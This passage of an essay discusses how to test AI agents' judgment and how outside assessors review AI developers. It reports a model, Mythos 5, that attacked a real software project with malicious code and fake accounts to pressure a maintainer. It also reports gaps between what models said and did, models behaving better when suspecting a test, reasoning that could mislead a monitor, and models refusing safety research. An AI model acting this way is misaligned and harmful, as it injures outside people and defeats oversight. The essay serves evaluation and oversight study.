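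Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful test, but with only four cases, a search that has an 80 per cent chance of catching each one will still catch all four 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

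### When everything sounds right

Before a company lets an agent close incidents, it needs to know whether the agent's judgment is good. Reading what the agent writes is a poor way to find out, because a model with excellent judgment and a model with only interactional expertise would both produce fluent explanations.

Suppose a model with sound judgment writes a convincing incident report 95 per cent of the time, and a model without it does so 90 per cent of the time. A manager who starts out 50 per cent confident that a model has sound judgment should be about 51 per cent confident after reading one convincing report. Reading a hundred more wouldn't help much if they were all convincing for the same reason.

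The manager also has to notice when a report is wrong. People who lack a group's experience are often poor at this. For example, blind judges accepted invented accounts of sighted people crossing a road. If the manager learned about outages from the same runbooks as the model, he may share its mistakes. A senior engineer would be better at spotting them, but she needs the advice less. Asking the model how it reached its conclusion helps only to a limited extent, because models can misdescribe their own methods.

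### Taste that nobody can explain

Automated researchers may also become harder to supervise as they get better at their work. A new doctoral student mostly follows earlier papers and does the calculations in front of her. After twenty years she has hunches about which lines of work will succeed, but often can't justify them. An agent that runs several papers' worth of experiments in a week might reach that stage quickly, with hunches drawn from results that no person has had time to read. Its supervisors could let it direct research based on hunches they don't understand, or they could demand reasons for every choice and lose much of the speed they wanted.

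Human experts can't always give reasons either. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts that the first fire chief Klein interviewed said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief said, "It's not written down." Cities still send such people into burning buildings because they have a record of getting crews out. On this view, supervisors should judge an automated researcher by its record too, and demanding explanations might only teach it to produce ones that sound good.

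This is a good reply where a record exists, but for rare and serious mistakes the record has to be very long. If a model's true rate of failure is f, the chance that it makes n independent decisions without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/n, so a hundred decisions without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. Lowering that figure to 1 per cent would take about 300 such decisions. A laboratory that made ten release decisions a year would need thirty years, and it might not learn which decisions had been mistakes.

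A fire chief is also the same person next year, but developers replace their models every few months, and the new version may judge differently. Kopka and Feufel, for example, found that prompts that had helped GPT-5.1 did not help GPT-5.2. Thousands of copies of one model may also all ignore the same promising idea, whereas a city has many chiefs whose hunches differ. Defenders of automation expect that humans will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can correct such shared errors. That should work for errors that are visible in the results, but not for an experiment that nobody ran, because it has no results to evaluate.

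Supervisors could deal with part of this by running a random sample of the experiments that the model advised against. If one in twenty turned out well, they would know roughly how often the model rejects good experiments, which they can't learn from its successes. This would be cheap where an experiment costs a few dollars, but it wouldn't help much with a project that takes a team a year.

### Three ways to test judgment

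In a blind comparison, a model and several practitioners decide the same cases, and other practitioners judge the decisions without knowing who made them. Blinding matters because some judges trust a machine too much and others mark down anything they think a machine wrote. Judges may also reward good prose, so an organiser could reduce every answer to a decision, the main reason for it and what would change it, much as the organisers of Collins's game removed signs of style.

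This measures agreement with a group's standard. A group may have little shared standard for judging ordinary alignment proposals, as the TASTE study found, and the scores would then be mostly noise.

The second kind of test is adapted from ShadowBox, a training method that Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer, devised and Klein then developed. A trainee reads a scenario that stops at several points. At each one she ranks a few possible actions, goals, or things to find out, and writes down why. She then sees how a panel of experts ranked them and why. This is meant to help her see the situation as the experts do without their having to be present. A model could be scored by comparing its answers with the experts' in the same way.

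Take the payment outage ten minutes after the rollback. A panel of engineers might rank the options like this:

| Option | Panel's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the incoming requests | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep watching the error graph | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Close the incident | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Restart the database | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of options. Here it is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The model partly agrees with the panel, but it would still have closed the incident. The first choice and the written reasons are more informative than the overall score.

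The list of options is also a weakness, because "count the incoming requests" reveals what the engineer had to think of herself. A better version would ask the model what it would do before showing it any options. The panel can also be wrong, but if the scenarios come from real incidents, the organisers can check its answers against what happened.

The third test compares a model's timestamped advice on live cases with the later outcomes, instead of relying on a panel. This rules out the possibility that the model had read about the incident or that the case writer had tidied the evidence. The model should give probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance that a recovery is false. The usual score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the recovery was false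 and 0.09 if it was real.

An average of these scores can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose one recovery in ten is false. A model that always gives a 10 per cent chance of a false recovery will average 0.09, and one that always gives zero will average 0.10. The second model scores almost as well even though it misses every false recovery. The team would therefore also have to count the false recoveries each model caught and the times it woke somebody unnecessarily. In 200 incidents there would be only about 20 false recoveries, so the difference between catching 12 and 15 could easily be luck.

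Advice also changes outcomes if people follow it. The engineer could write down her own decision before reading the model's. The company could then compare the two without hiding a warning from her that might be right. This may delay her by the time it takes to type a line.

Alignment researchers could use the same approach more often than they might expect. Before the researcher runs his fresh scenarios, he and the agent can each predict the deception rate. Comparing their predictions with the results over many experiments would show who predicts more accurately. This wouldn't work for the decision to release a model, because the outcome of that decision may never become clear.

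### Saying and doing

All three tests can be taken in writing, but what a model writes may differ from what it does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted an attack on a real software project outside the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations.

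The institute then studied the behaviour in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said that attacking would harm real people. Six of the seven models they compared showed this gap between what they said and what they did. The finding depends partly on the question, since the researchers saw clear evidence of a gap in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

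One possible explanation, suggested by Järviniemi and colleagues, is that alignment training works better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of the training. Their results also show that models often didn't consider possible harm. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in between 11 and 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. As with the harmless carwash question, the models could supply the relevant knowledge when asked but often didn't use it while working.

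When Mythos 5 did give reasons, they were often bad. It frequently concluded that the maintainer was simulated, from evidence that fitted a real person just as well. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could take that conclusion as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Opus 5.5 was the only model that didn't attack. That may be real progress, but the researchers think it is partly because the model more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it realised too often that it was in a simulation. Similarly, an outage agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a drill could pass every drill and still behave badly in a real outage.

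People also sometimes act against their own advice. An engineer may sincerely say that nobody should close an incident early and then do it at four in the morning. Colleagues learn which engineers do this by working with them, and agents need a similar check. A company could put its agent in a realistic simulated outage, with the same tools and pressure to finish, and compare what it does with what it recommended on paper. A difference between the two would be a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow, even if both scores were high.

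Watching models work can also reveal problems that nobody would think to ask about. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, both now about a year old, often refused to do the research.

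### What the assessors need to know

Outside assessors who judge whether a company's safeguards work are in much the same position as the manager reading incident reports. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

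The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Although they specialize in this kind of assessment, they would have rated the monitoring more highly from the public report alone. In Collins's terms, the withheld examples were relational tacit knowledge of the simplest kind, which is knowledge that someone keeps secret.

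Anthropic has since given a METR team much more access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't block. Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories, but METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

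This is close to how Collins learned gravitational-wave physics, and it should give the assessors some of the knowledge that never reaches a report, such as which alerts the staff take seriously. Access alone isn't enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Newcomers to a company also learn to tolerate the problems their colleagues tolerate, and an assessor who stays long enough may do the same. Assessors who have worked inside several companies could compare what each one tolerates.

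One assessment shows how much access to inside information can matter. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and some fifteen interviews. Anthropic's public report had described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that more than two seemed plausible. Neither version is false, but they would give a reader rather different impressions.

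METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check this very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She declined to share it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

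In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September against relying on assessors in this way. Outsiders may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, she wrote, but they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other scientists can form their own views and find out which evaluators are good. She worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and thinks a careful reader can interpret the report on it about as well as she can.

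Collins would probably doubt that last claim, since the Glasgow physicists could read about the Russian measurements for years without learning how long to keep doubting. But the examples that changed METR's mind about monitoring could be published. Cotra's proposal would address the part of the problem that publishing can solve. Outsiders would still argue about judgment, but they would be working from the same facts.

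### What people forget

All these checks need people who are good at the work, and handing the work to machines may make such people scarcer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for some years may have lost the skills she needs to take over. She also needs time to work out what state the plant is in, but she has to take over when time is shortest.

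Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants did well partly because their operators had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even where they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample is small, but the result is worrying for work that is nearly all thinking. But flying became much safer over the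 decades in which cockpits became automated, so automation may be worth some loss of skill.

The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 procedures. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

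| Procedures | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors' reliance on the software caused the drop, then within three months they lost some of the skill they had gained from years of practice.

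The study can't establish that cause, because it compared two periods and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of procedures had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The last row gives this some support, since even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. A trial that gave the software to randomly chosen doctors and then tested all the doctors without it would provide much better evidence.

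Later work has looked at people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Among the assistant's users, those who asked mainly for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster. The experiment covered one short session with a chat assistant and measured skill that people failed to gain rather than skill they lost, though the effect would be much the same for a company that needs new engineers every year.

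The payment engineer learned from ordinary outages that a backlog takes about fifteen minutes to clear. Suppose her company has 120 incidents a year and six engineers, who each handle 20. If an agent resolves nine in ten by itself, each engineer will handle only the two strangest. Her successor may never see enough normal recoveries to find an abnormal one suspicious.

As long as a person has to approve closing an incident, she needs to know what a real recovery looks like. It may not matter if people lose a skill that nobody needs any more, such as quick long division, which few engineers can still do.

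The company could give every fifth incident to an engineer and hide the agent's advice until she has written down her own decision. This would keep the engineers in practice, and the company could compare their written decisions with those of the agent's next version. But if the agent would have restored payments in five minutes and the engineer takes twenty, customers face another fifteen minutes of failures, so the company might reasonably exempt its busiest shopping days.
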